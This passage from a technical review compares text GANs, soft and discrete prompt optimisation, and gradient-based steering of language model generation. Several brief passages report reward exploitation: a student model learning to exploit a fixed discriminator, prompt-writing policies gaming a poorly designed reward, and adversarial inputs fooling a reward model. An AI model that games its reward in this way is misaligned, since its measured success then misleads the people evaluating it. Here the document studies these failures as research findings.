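Yu and colleagues saw related instability when they updated the generator many times per discriminator update. The discriminator fell behind the generator and gave misleading rewards. Training was more stable when they updated the discriminator frequently on fresh samples.

### The Texygen comparison

Lu and colleagues compared text GANs on Texygen, their group's benchmarking platform. They report that the relaxation-based systems of Kusner and Hernández-Lobato and of Rajeswar and colleagues were far less reliable than systems related to SeqGAN. The relaxation-based systems' output was "seldom readable" and had severely collapsed.

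This judgement deserves some caution, because Lu and colleagues give no scores for either system and several of them had also developed SeqGAN. But Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, tested discrete and continuous models under the same protocol, and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues cite their study as evidence that discrete methods did better than relaxations. The continuous models in that study used plain soft tokens, and Semeniuta and colleagues left the Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through estimator for later work.

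Neither type of GAN was convincingly better than a plain language model. Semeniuta and colleagues trained on 600,000 short sentences, gave each model 100 trials to find good settings, then retrained its best version seven times. Adversarial training consistently hurt performance during the search for settings.

### Measuring quality and diversity together

SeqGAN measured only quality, using BLEU, human ratings or the oracle. A model that repeats one good sentence can score very well on all of these. Texygen added *Self-BLEU*, which measures how much a model's outputs resemble one another, so a high score means little variety. But with two scores per model, it was often unclear which model was better.

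Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) resolved this in *Language GANs Falling Short* by running each model at many sampling temperatures and comparing the resulting curves of quality against diversity. The sampling temperature divides the logits before the softmax when the model generates text. Lowering it makes the output more predictable and usually more correct. Unlike the Gumbel-softmax temperature, it has no role in computing gradients.

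On the oracle task, lowering the temperature was enough to beat the GANs on their own measure:

| Model | Improbability under the oracle |
|---|---|
| Likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At a temperature of 0.001 the model writes the same sequence every time, which shows how little this measure means by itself. Here are scores for both properties on news sentences, from Lu and colleagues and from Caccia and colleagues:

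| Model | BLEU-4 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-4 (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SeqGAN | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| RankGAN | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| MaliGAN | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| LeakGAN | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| TextGAN | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood, temperature 1 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

At its normal temperature, likelihood training beat SeqGAN, RankGAN and MaliGAN on both measures, as the tables of Lu and colleagues already showed. LeakGAN had a higher BLEU, but a different team's likelihood model later beat it on both measures at a temperature of 0.8. TextGAN, which trains its generator through softened word choices, produced nearly the same text every time.

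BLEU is still a poor measure of quality. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues built a model that only counts five-word phrases, and its output was nonsense but scored almost exactly the same as human text on BLEU-5. Caccia and colleagues therefore also used scores from two separate language models, one trained on real text to measure quality and the other trained on generated text to measure diversity. Likelihood training did better than adversarial training on these scores too.

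Caccia and colleagues gave the GANs an advantage in the comparison. They built their own score-function GAN from the best features of earlier ones and gave it 300 trials, six times as many as the likelihood model. Its best versions had the smallest learning rates and a lot of pretraining, so they had moved little from the likelihood solution. The variety of the generator's output dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Much of the apparent improvement in writing in earlier papers may therefore have been equivalent to lowering the sampling temperature. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulty of training a GAN on discrete text.

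GANs trained with pathwise gradients did no better. Likelihood training also beat FM-GAN, which Caccia and colleagues considered the best GAN without reinforcement learning, even though both FM-GAN's temperature and its noise were tuned. Alihosseini, Montahaei and Soleymani Baghshah (2019), in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*, also found likelihood training best on measures that combine quality and diversity in one number. In 2020, the survey *Neural Language Generation* called the benefits of GANs for text "rather unclear".

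### ScratchGAN's reply

All the score-function GANs in that comparison started from a pretrained language model. Among the pathwise GANs, those by Kusner and Hernández-Lobato and by Rajeswar and colleagues started from random weights. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues suspected that pretraining kept GANs too close to the maximum-likelihood solution to improve on it. They trained their system, ScratchGAN, using REINFORCE without pretraining.

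"Training Language GANs from Scratch" made three main changes. The discriminator scored the text after every token, so the generator could still earn some reward for a good beginning when the sentence as a whole was bad. The paper also used large batches of 512 or 768 sentences to reduce the variance of the gradient, and this change helped most. Finally, it regularised the discriminator heavily to stop it from memorising the training text.

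A fourth setting is easy to overlook. In the best version for news sentences, each token's update multiplied later rewards by 0.23 for every step of distance. The next token's reward therefore counted for 23% and the one after that for 5%. ScratchGAN made the score-function gradient workable partly by ignoring nearly all of a token's long-term effects. (On Wikipedia text the best factor was 0.79, which still gives a reward ten tokens away less than 10% of its weight.)

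Training was stable, with no collapse in 50 runs from different random seeds. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of sentence embeddings for generated and real text. ScratchGAN scored 0.015 on news, compared with 0.084 for a version of SeqGAN without pretraining, and did slightly better than likelihood training. But its perplexity on unseen news was 154, which means it was on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 154 equally likely ones. Likelihood training had a perplexity of 42. Perplexity favours models trained to minimise it, but the likelihood model's samples were also more varied according to the separate language-model scores. One ScratchGAN sentence begins "Keith is also held in 2005 and Ted's a successful campaign spokeswoman".

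ScratchGAN, a text GAN, trained from random weights and roughly matched likelihood training on some measures, but this gave no practical reason to prefer a GAN over likelihood training. The paper lists two pathwise methods among its failed attempts: a straight-through gradient with a Wasserstein loss, and a generator that passed word embeddings directly to the discriminator.

### A case where the pathwise gradient did better

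The clearest result in favour of a relaxed gradient comes from Zhu (2020), in *Boosting Naturalness of Language in Task-oriented Dialogues via Adversarial Training*. The task was to turn a list of facts, such as a restaurant's name, cuisine and location, into a natural reply. Zhu trained the same kind of generator with a straight-through Gumbel-softmax at a temperature of 0.1 and with reinforcement learning. These are the BLEU-4 scores:

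| Dataset | No discriminator | Score-function | Straight-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E restaurants | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.683 |
| Televisions | 0.618 | 0.605 | 0.625 |
| Laptops | 0.564 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Hotels | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.945 |
| Restaurants | 0.753 | 0.796 | 0.831 |

The straight-through version performed best on all five datasets. On the first dataset, human raters also found its replies more natural than those of the generator trained without a discriminator (2.84 vs. 2.45 on a scale from 1 to 3).

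It helped that the replies were short and that the facts largely determined their content. Zhu also trained the generator by likelihood for two epochs before adversarial training and kept the likelihood loss afterwards, which would limit collapse. During training, the generator read the previous words of a human reply. If it also did so in the adversarial updates, the straight-through estimator's bias could not compound across generated tokens.

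### Adversarial training of large language models

Text GANs have returned with much larger generators. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a GAN for *distillation*, which means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. The student is the generator, and the discriminator learns to distinguish its responses from the teacher's. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which OpenAI offers only as a service, so the student could learn from its text but not its probabilities. After training, the student Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct performed comparably to the teacher in an automatic evaluation on chat prompts.

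Ye and colleagues train the student with GRPO, a score-function method. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output layer, so the two share a vocabulary and soft tokens would have been possible. As in SeqGAN, the student first imitates the real data, here the teacher's responses, and the discriminator keeps training alongside it. When they trained against a fixed discriminator, the student learned to exploit it.

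Cai and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, apply the same idea to reasoning tasks that have expert answers but no automatic check. A critic compares the model's answer with the expert's and tries to identify which is which. They train both networks by reinforcement learning, which also uses the score-function gradient. The critic is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so the reward it gives has no usable gradient.

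## Soft prompts compared with searches over real words

The effect of the choice of gradient is easier to see when optimising a prompt than when training a text GAN, where two networks change at once. The language model stays fixed, and only a short piece of its input changes. Researchers can fill the same few positions with free vectors, which plain gradient descent can adjust, or with real words, which require a search.

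### Prompt tuning

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, proposed the simplest version with free vectors:

1. Choose a number of prompt positions and give each one a vector of the same length as a token embedding.
2. Put these vectors in front of the embedded input text and run the frozen model.
3. Compute the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, backpropagate to the prompt vectors, and adjust only those.

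The trained vectors are a *soft prompt*. The training data supply the correct answer, so the model doesn't need to sample, and the loss is a differentiable function of the vectors. Unlike a soft token, which is always a weighted average of real embeddings, a soft-prompt vector can be any list of numbers.

With the largest T5 model (11 billion weights), prompt tuning matched training all the weights on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. It did less well with smaller models. The prompt had 100 vectors by default, though the largest model did well with just one. A prompt-tuned T5-Large also beat GPT-3, a model over 220 times its size, but GPT-3 was given only a few examples in a written prompt, while T5's prompt was trained on whole datasets.

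### Ranking token swaps by gradient

If the prompt has to consist of real tokens, a program can still compute the gradient $g$ of the objective with respect to the embedding $e$ of a current token. Replacing that token with one whose embedding is $e'$ should then change the objective by about

$$(e' - e)\cdot g.$$

*HotFlip* (2017) used this *first-order estimate* to choose single-character substitutions. Since $e \cdot g$ is the same for every candidate, ranking the whole vocabulary takes only one product $e' \cdot g$ per token.

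Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, applied the estimate to prompts:

1. Start with placeholder tokens.
2. At one position, compute $g$ on a batch of examples and shortlist the tokens with the largest $e' \cdot g$, typically 10 to 100 of them.
3. Run the model with each shortlisted token in place and keep the best.
4. Repeat, and return the prompt that does best on held-out data.

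On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, RoBERTa-large identified the sentiment correctly 91.4% of the time with AutoPrompt, compared with 85.2% with a handwritten prompt and 96.7% after training all the weights. AutoPrompt also chose which output words counted as "positive" and "negative", so the prompt may not account for all of the improvement over the handwritten one. A test of factual recall isolates the prompt's effect better, because the output words are the answers themselves. AutoPrompt got 43.3% of the facts right, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method that used a single prompt.

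### How often the estimate is wrong

The estimate follows a straight line from the current token's embedding, but a swap moves the embedding to another token's, and the slope can change along the way. Suppose that embeddings are single numbers, the current token is at 0, and the score at $x$ is $x - x^2/2$. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated gains for tokens at 0.5, 1 and 3 are 0.5, 1 and 3. The real changes are 0.375, 0.5 and −1.5. The bias of straight-through gradients comes from the same kind of extrapolation.

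The estimate ranks the worst token first. This is a general weakness of linear estimation, which gives the highest scores to the tokens farthest along the gradient, where the estimate is usually least reliable. The estimate is also calculated with the rest of the prompt held fixed, so it doesn't identify pairs of swaps that help only in combination.

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the estimated ranking of token swaps with the true one. The objective was a network's score for how well a passage matches a search query. The estimate identified the best swap 9% of the time and was right to within the top ten 58% of the time. That is far better than chance with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but too unreliable to use without checking the candidates.

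AutoPrompt therefore needs its shortlist, because the gradient only narrows the choice of tokens, and the method then picks one by actually evaluating each candidate. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how changes in the input affect language models, still uses this method, with a shortlist of 50 tokens.

Even with these evaluations, the search can get stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B. They found that the success of a gradient-guided search depended heavily on its starting prompt. Their own method builds its starting prompts without gradients and uses the gradient for only about half of its later swaps. For the rest, it draws replacement tokens from the language model's predictions.

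### Projecting a soft prompt to the nearest tokens

A program could also take ordinary gradient steps and move each vector to the nearest token embedding after every step, but this undoes small steps. If two token embeddings are at 0 and 1, and a vector starts at 0 and takes steps of 0.2, it moves to 0.2, returns to 0, and never reaches 1.

Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this with a method called PEZ, which keeps a soft copy of the prompt:

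1. Find the nearest real token to each soft vector.
2. Run the model on those real tokens and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply that gradient to the soft vectors, without moving them to the tokens.
4. Repeat, and return the nearest real tokens at the end.

In the example, the soft copy moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, and at 0.6 the nearest token changes. PEZ needs no shortlist and only one forward and one backward pass per step. But it never checks whether a particular swap helps, so it relies more on the gradient than AutoPrompt does.

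Wen and colleagues compared ten real tokens with ten soft vectors on GPT-2 Large. These are the accuracies for SST-2 and for AG News, where the task is to sort news stories into four topics:

| Prompt | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template only | 80.8% | 58.3% |
| Real tokens, projected after every step | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| Real tokens, PEZ | 88.1% | 77.1% |
| Soft prompt | 93.4% | 92.8% |

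PEZ achieved just over half of the soft prompt's improvement on each dataset. But its prompts consist of real tokens, so they can be used with other models, whereas a soft prompt's vectors fit only one model's embedding space. The PEZ prompts for SST-2 raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a larger model from another family, from 58.7% to about 72%.

### Searching with the reward alone

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, don't use the task model's gradient at all. They train a policy that writes prompts:

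1. The policy, a small trainable layer inside a frozen distilGPT-2, samples a prompt of two or five tokens.
2. The task model reads the prompt together with the training examples, and its answers determine a reward.
3. A reinforcement-learning update changes the small layer to make high-reward prompts more likely.

Deng and colleagues used a form of soft Q-learning for the update rule instead of REINFORCE because it often worked better than common policy-gradient methods in their early tests. Like a score-function method, it needs only the value of the reward, so the task model can be a black box. But their results don't directly measure how well the score-function estimator would do.

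With RoBERTa-large and 16 training examples per class, the average accuracies on seven classification datasets were:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 56.7% |
| Handwritten prompt | 68.6% |
| Soft prompt | 69.2% |
| Training all the weights | 69.5% |
| RLPrompt, five tokens | 75.8% |

Here real words beat the soft prompt, the reverse of what Wen and colleagues found. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. A soft prompt has thousands of adjustable numbers and can easily overfit a few dozen examples, and its accuracy on SST-2 varied widely between runs. On AG News, the soft prompt's lead over PEZ was 16 points with the full dataset but only 4 points with two examples per class, in a slightly different setup. AutoPrompt also does worse with little data. Its accuracy on SST-2 was 75.0% in this comparison, while Shin and colleagues reported 91.4% with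 the full training set.

### When a network scores the result

In these classification tasks, the objective was the probability of a known answer or a reward computed from that probability. If the objective is a separate network's score, it matters whether that network takes the prompt itself or the language model's response as input.

Wen and colleagues tested the first case with CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption matches an image. The gradient of the score can reach the caption directly. They optimised eight-token captions for a given image, used Stable Diffusion to generate new images from them, and measured the new images' similarity to the original with a larger CLIP model not used in the optimisation. PEZ scored between 0.60 and 0.71 on four sets of images. Soft prompts scored between 0.41 and 0.55, although Stable Diffusion and the CLIP model used for optimisation share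 a text encoder.

Restricting prompts to real words did not fully prevent overfitting. Lengthening PEZ prompts kept improving the CLIP score used for optimisation, but prompts of about 16 tokens produced the best images. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) describes a similar problem with optimising a text's position in a language model's ranking. Optimising a soft prompt for longer kept lowering its loss, but the rounded text became less effective and harder to read.

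If the scoring network reads what the language model writes, sampled tokens block the gradient again, even with a soft prompt. RLPrompt still works because it uses only the reward's value. Deng and colleagues used it to find prompts that make GPT-2 rewrite negative reviews as positive ones, rewarding outputs that kept the content and changed the sentiment. On a combined measure of content, style and fluency, RLPrompt scored 61.4, compared with 53.4 for handwritten prompts and 59.6 for a method that trained GPT-2's own weights with reinforcement learning. Training easily collapsed unless they normalised each reward against those of other prompts for the same input, which includes subtracting a baseline.

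A policy that writes only real words can also exploit a badly chosen reward. Deng and colleagues warn that if the reward is the probability of the correct class, the search may find prompts that make one class very likely whatever the input. They instead reward the margin between the probabilities of the correct class and the most likely wrong class, and multiply it by a large number when the answer is right.

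A relaxation such as the Gumbel-softmax could in principle carry the gradient from the task model back to a network that writes prompts. *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) trains such a network together with the task model. The Gumbel-softmax generally gave worse results in this setting, so the method trains the network to imitate prompts known to produce correct answers.

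### Why the winning prompts read as nonsense

AutoPrompt's best prompt for RoBERTa on SST-2 was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", placed after the review. One of RLPrompt's prompts for changing sentiment was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". A PEZ prompt for film reviews was ungrammatical but contained the relevant words "immature", "energetic" and "screenplay".

One reason is that the objective rewards a prompt only for its effect on the model. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ prompts of five tokens, and hardly any of them are readable English. A search that doesn't favor readable English will therefore usually end on an unreadable prompt, even if readable ones work just as well on average.

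In at least one case, requiring fluency also made the results worse. When Deng and colleagues restricted the policy to fluent prompts, the prompts' perplexity fell from about 254,000 to 82, but the score for preserving content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. Wen and colleagues added only a weak penalty for poor fluency, which barely changed accuracy on the original model and slightly improved transfer to most other models.

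RLPrompt's nonsense prompts also transferred between models, often from small ones to larger ones without losing performance, so they don't depend only on the quirks of one network. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) found that language models process machine-made prompts differently from human ones at every stage, but it could not explain why the machine-made ones work better.

### What rounding to words loses

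Training a soft prompt freely and then rounding it to the nearest tokens is simpler than any of these searches but often works badly, partly because rounding discards so much information. Ten soft vectors for GPT-2 Large contain 12,800 adjustable numbers. After rounding, they become ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which convey at most 15.6 bits each, or 156 bits in total.

The nearest tokens can also be unrelated to what the soft prompt does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large with an added penalty for distance from the embeddings of a chosen text. They used 62 texts that had nothing to do with the task, some of them instructions for other tasks and the rest random passages. On average, the soft prompts stayed accurate while rounding almost exactly to these texts:

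| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Word overlap after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98% |
| SST-5 (five levels of sentiment) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94% |
| AG News | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 96% |
| TREC (types of question) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86% |

One soft prompt for SST-5 rounded exactly to a line of computer code and still scored 50.5% accuracy. Choosing a text that correctly described the task gave no advantage, since the relative loss of accuracy was about 1.5% for both correct and irrelevant texts.

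Khashabi and colleagues explain that each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors, and a deep network can produce very different outputs for vectors that share a nearest token. The effect was stronger in larger models. On SST-2, the smallest GPT-2 lost 1.2% of its accuracy and the largest lost 0.2%.

This experiment deliberately pulled the prompts toward unrelated text, so it doesn't show that rounding always destroys a soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested rounding on models that process images and text. Replacing every trained vector with its nearest text token still gave better performance than the untuned model on six of eight datasets, but kept only part of the soft prompt's gain.

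Even when the words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors make sense, rounding to them may not capture what the prompt learned. Lester and colleagues found clusters such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally" near their vectors, and the words used to initialise a prompt often remained nearby after training. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) reports that in six models, between 84% and 100% of the vectors were still nearer to their starting word than to any other, although in five of those models they had moved far from it.

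The same study trained a soft prompt to make a model imitate a teacher trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The soft prompt removed 86.8% of the difference between the model's token probabilities and the teacher's, measured by KL divergence. Written instructions to check and verify the work removed at most 2.1%, even though the soft prompt also seemed to encourage checking, since it made words such as "But" and "Check" more likely. People wrote those instructions, and a search over real words might have done better.

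*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) tries to train a separate model to translate soft prompts into words, and says that no reliable translator existed before. According to *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025), soft prompts remain the more common way to use gradients when a model's weights are available.

Prompt tuning shows that a frozen model can make good use of vectors that match no real word, and Nel cites it as evidence that language models can process soft tokens. But an optimiser chose those vectors for their effect on the model, and experiments by Khashabi and colleagues show that this effect can have little to do with the nearest words. Prompt tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model will treat a mixture of "good" and "excellent" as something close to either word.

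## Steering generation with reward gradients at run time

Developers train a soft prompt once and use it for every input. A program can instead compute a new gradient for each text while the model is generating it. The program uses the gradient to adjust the network's activations or logits, which are continuous, and leaves the weights fixed. This avoids the longest part of the path a training gradient would have to follow, but it requires backpropagation every time someone uses the model.

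### The Plug and Play Language Model

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, controlled the topic and sentiment of text from a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters. A transformer's later predictions depend on the earlier text only through the keys and values it has stored. Changing the stored numbers therefore changes what the model writes next without altering any word already written. For each new token, the procedure is:

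1. Run the model and compute $\log p(a \mid x)$, where $p(a \mid x)$ is a small *attribute model*'s estimate of the probability that the text $x$ has the desired attribute $a$.
2. Backpropagate this to the stored keys and values, along with a penalty on the KL divergence between the changed and original next-token probabilities.
3. Move the keys and values a small step along the gradient, and repeat 3 to 10 times.
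4. Compute new next-token probabilities $\tilde p$ from the changed keys and values.
5. Combine them with the original probabilities $p$ as $\tilde p^{\gamma} p^{1-\gamma}$, rescaled to sum to 1, with $\gamma$ between 0.8 and 0.95.
6. Draw the next token as usual.

Step 5 is a fluency correction. If the gradient steps raise a word's probability from one in a million to 0.2, the combination with $\gamma = 0.9$ lowers it to about 0.06 before rescaling.

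For topics, the attribute model is a list of words, and $\log p(a \mid x)$ is the log of the total probability that the next token is one of them. Computing this objective from the activations doesn't require sampling a token, so the gradient is exact. For sentiment, the attribute model is a one-layer classifier that also needs the next token as input. Dathathri and colleagues considered REINFORCE and the Gumbel-softmax here but expected both to slow convergence, so they used a plain soft token, which they acknowledge is biased. But the model draws a real token after each soft one, so the errors can't multiply as they do along a chain of soft tokens.

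Human raters judged whether each text had the intended attribute and scored its fluency from 1 to 5:

| Method | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Best of several samples | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient steps | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradient steps, best of several samples | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

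(The attribute model picks the best sample, after a filter removes repetitive ones.)

For topics, nearly all the improvement came from the gradient. For sentiment, picking the best of several ordinary samples did slightly better than the gradient and didn't reduce fluency. Which method works better seems to depend on how often GPT-2 produces the attribute unaided. Without steering, 35% of its texts were negative. The gradient raised this only to 38%, while picking the best sample raised it to 55%. Only 4% of its texts were positive, and the gradient raised this to 42%, compared with 28% for picking the best sample.

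At normal step sizes, steering made the text only slightly more repetitive. The measure of distinct three-word phrases fell from 0.93 to 0.92 when steering towards a topic. Steering also cut the share of toxic texts from 63.6% to 4.6% on prompts optimised to provoke racist output.

Dathathri and colleagues also compared steering with score-function training, using a GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues had trained to write positive text. Human raters found 84% of the steered texts positive, compared with 27% of the trained model's. (The main results table gives 13% for the trained model, apparently because it averages in a zero for negative text, which that model was never meant to write.) The advantage nearly disappeared when an automatic classifier judged the texts. It labelled 78% of the trained model's texts positive, and found that 79% of the steered texts had the intended sentiment, whether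 positive or negative.

The method is very slow. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reports that on GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, generating each token took 3.116 seconds with ten gradient steps, compared with 0.060 seconds without steering. At those speeds, a 256-token text would take 13 minutes instead of 15 seconds.

Their own method uses no gradient at run time. A smaller language model predicts the next token twice, once as if the text had the desired attribute and once as if it had the opposite one. Comparing the two predictions gives a probability of the attribute for each possible next token, and the program uses these probabilities to reweight the large model's predictions. The method took 0.095 seconds per token and controlled sentiment slightly more strongly than Plug and Play.

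### Optimising a whole text

Plug and Play plans at most one token ahead, which is a handicap when the goal concerns the whole text, such as leading up to a given ending. Two methods from 2022 adjust every position together. Both define an *energy*,

$$E(y) = -\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(y),$$

where each $f_i$ is a differentiable score for something the text should have, such as fluency or certain keywords, and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. They then repeat the update

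$$y \leftarrow y - \eta \nabla E(y) + \text{noise}.$$

This procedure is called *Langevin dynamics*. The noise makes the result a random sample that favours low energy, so repeated runs give different texts.

*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) represents $y$ as a list of logits for each position and feeds the resulting soft tokens to the model. It takes 2,000 steps, gradually reducing the noise. Generating one short story ending with GPT2-XL took about 34 seconds.

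Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, work with embeddings instead, and move each one to the nearest real token after every step. Their method, MuCoLa, replaces fixed weights with thresholds, such as a toxicity probability below 0.01. A constraint's weight grows while the text violates it and shrinks toward zero once the text satisfies it, leaving only the language model's own probability to optimise. Using embeddings also saves enough memory to handle up to 500 tokens, whereas the program ran out of memory beyond 20 with logits. Even so, MuCoLa takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary generation. Its classifiers must also share the language model's embedding table, as a reward model must when it takes soft tokens as input.

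Both teams tested their methods on writing a sentence that contains four or five given words. NeuroLogic, a search method designed for this task, uses no gradients:

| Method | Required words included | Perplexity | Human fluency rating (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLogic | 91.0% | 28.6 | 2.53 |
| COLD | 94.5% | 55.0 | 2.07 |
| MuCoLa | 99.7% | 23.5 | 2.29 |

The gradient methods included more of the words, but human raters preferred NeuroLogic's sentences.

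*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) identifies a flaw in COLD that may explain why MuCoLa does better. COLD samples from a distribution over continuous vectors, which can differ greatly from the intended distribution over real texts. Suppose token A has lower energy than token B, so A should appear more often. If A lies at the bottom of a narrow valley and B at the bottom of a wide one, the sampler can still spend most of its time near B. The widths of the valleys depend on the energy of mixtures of tokens, which has no meaning for real text.

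Looking ahead takes less computation with a *value function*, a small network that learns to predict the reward of a finished response from the language model's hidden state partway through. Before each token, the program moves the hidden state along the value function's gradient, without backpropagating through the language model or the reward model. The reward can be a black box, because the value function learns from finished responses and their scores. But the program is following the gradient of a predicted reward. Training on ordinary hidden states doesn't determine that gradient in directions the hidden state never moves without editing, so large edits are unreliable.

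### When the text degenerates

Steering moves the network away from its normal behavior, and it fails when it moves the network too far. Dathathri and colleagues warn that without the fluency terms, the gradient soon produces text that satisfies the attribute model but is unrealistic.

Repetition results partly from the word-list objective, which is highest when all the probability is on listed words at every step. A perfect optimiser would therefore produce only listed words. When Dathathri and colleagues combined unlikely subjects and topics, they had to double or triple the step size. One resulting text, about pizza but steered toward outer space, contained the phrase "space for an outdoor space space". They reduced the repetition by steering only the first 20 tokens, or by changing the keys and values of only the five most recent tokens.

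Embeddings that match no real token cause a separate problem. In early tests, Kumar and colleagues skipped the projection to real embeddings, and most of the low-energy results were garbled text. The energy included the language model's probability, but this did little to prevent the problem because that probability was also unreliable for inputs the model hadn't been trained on.

Fluency terms also conflict with the other goals. Qin and colleagues used COLD to write a sentence linking the beginning and end of a story, then removed one constraint at a time. Each removal improved the grammar rating, from 4.17 to between 4.35 and 4.61 out of 5, but made the whole story slightly less coherent. Because the full set of constraints could still produce clumsy text, they added a final step in which the language model lists its most likely tokens at each position and the optimised logits are used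 only to choose among them. AutoPrompt reverses these roles, using gradients to shortlist tokens and the language model to choose among them.

Fluency terms can themselves cause degeneration if the optimiser follows them too closely, because language models often give repeated phrases a high probability. Many of MuCoLa's 50-token texts ended in repetition.

### A proposal to drop the trained policy

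Between November 2019 and January 2020, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen used Ziegler and colleagues' code to train GPT-2 on his own preferences for music, written out as text. He reports in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* that he gave about 7,400 ratings, but the trained model won only 93 of 210 comparisons in a blind test. He mainly suspected that he had too few ratings, but he also thought that black-box reinforcement learning made poor use of a reward model that could supply gradients. He proposed dropping the trained policy entirely and optimising each text directly by gradient ascent on the reward model's score.

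In a 2020 online discussion of the idea, one participant said that it had occasionally come up at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but that nobody seemed to have pursued it. Nobody in the discussion could name a trial that used human feedback.

Branwen's proposal might fail because gradient ascent on a network's input is a standard way to find adversarial examples, and he found that such examples easily fooled his reward model. COLD and MuCoLa later used a similar approach, but their objectives were simpler than a model of human preferences. Both also included a language model in the energy function to keep the text close to real writing.

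### Reward guidance for diffusion language models

By 2026, researchers were using the gradients of full preference reward models to steer text from a different kind of generator, the *diffusion language model*. It starts with a row of blanks and predicts probabilities for all of them at once. It fills in the positions where its predictions are most confident, then predicts the remaining ones again. A single backward pass through the reward model can carry the gradient to the logits of all the blanks, without going through the generator.

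Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, take three gradient steps on these logits each time, before the model fills in the next token. The reward model needs a complete response as input, so the program has to put something in the blanks. Earlier methods used either soft tokens or the straight-through estimator. The new method, EntRGi, mixes the two at each position:

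$$e = (1-w)\, e_{\text{soft}} + w\, e_{\text{hard}}, \qquad w = \frac{H(q)}{\log K}$$

Here $e_{\text{soft}}$ is the soft token, $e_{\text{hard}}$ is the embedding of a sampled token, and the derivative passes only through $e_{\text{soft}}$. $H(q)$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities $q$, and $K$ is the size of the vocabulary, so $w$ runs from 0 when the generator is certain to 1 when every token is equally likely. The reward model therefore receives mostly the soft token when the generator is confident, and mostly the sampled token when it is uncertain, because the soft token could then be far from any real token's embedding. Reversing this weighting gave consistently worse results.

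The rule doesn't prevent every bad mixture. If the probability is split evenly between "yes" and "no", the entropy is only 0.69, while $\log K$ is about 11. The weight $w$ is therefore 0.06, and the reward model receives almost exactly the midpoint of the two words' embeddings. The program also samples each blank independently, so early on even the real tokens may not form a sensible sentence.

Tejaswi and colleagues tested the methods on Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, guided by a reward model with 1.7 billion. The table gives the reward of the best of four responses, then a score from 1 to 5 by a separate judge model that played no part in the guidance:

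| Method | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gradient | 2.99 / 4.15 | 1.65 / 3.91 | 5.11 / 4.02 |
| Soft tokens | 3.95 / 4.22 | 2.30 / 3.97 | 5.45 / 4.02 |
| Straight-through | 3.62 / 4.22 | 1.87 / 3.93 | 5.11 / 4.00 |
| EntRGi | 3.91 / 4.25 | 2.44 / 3.98 | 5.70 / 4.04 |

The gradient clearly raised the reward, but the judge's scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.10. EntRGi's judge scores were at most 0.03 higher than those of plain soft tokens, a difference about the size of the standard errors.

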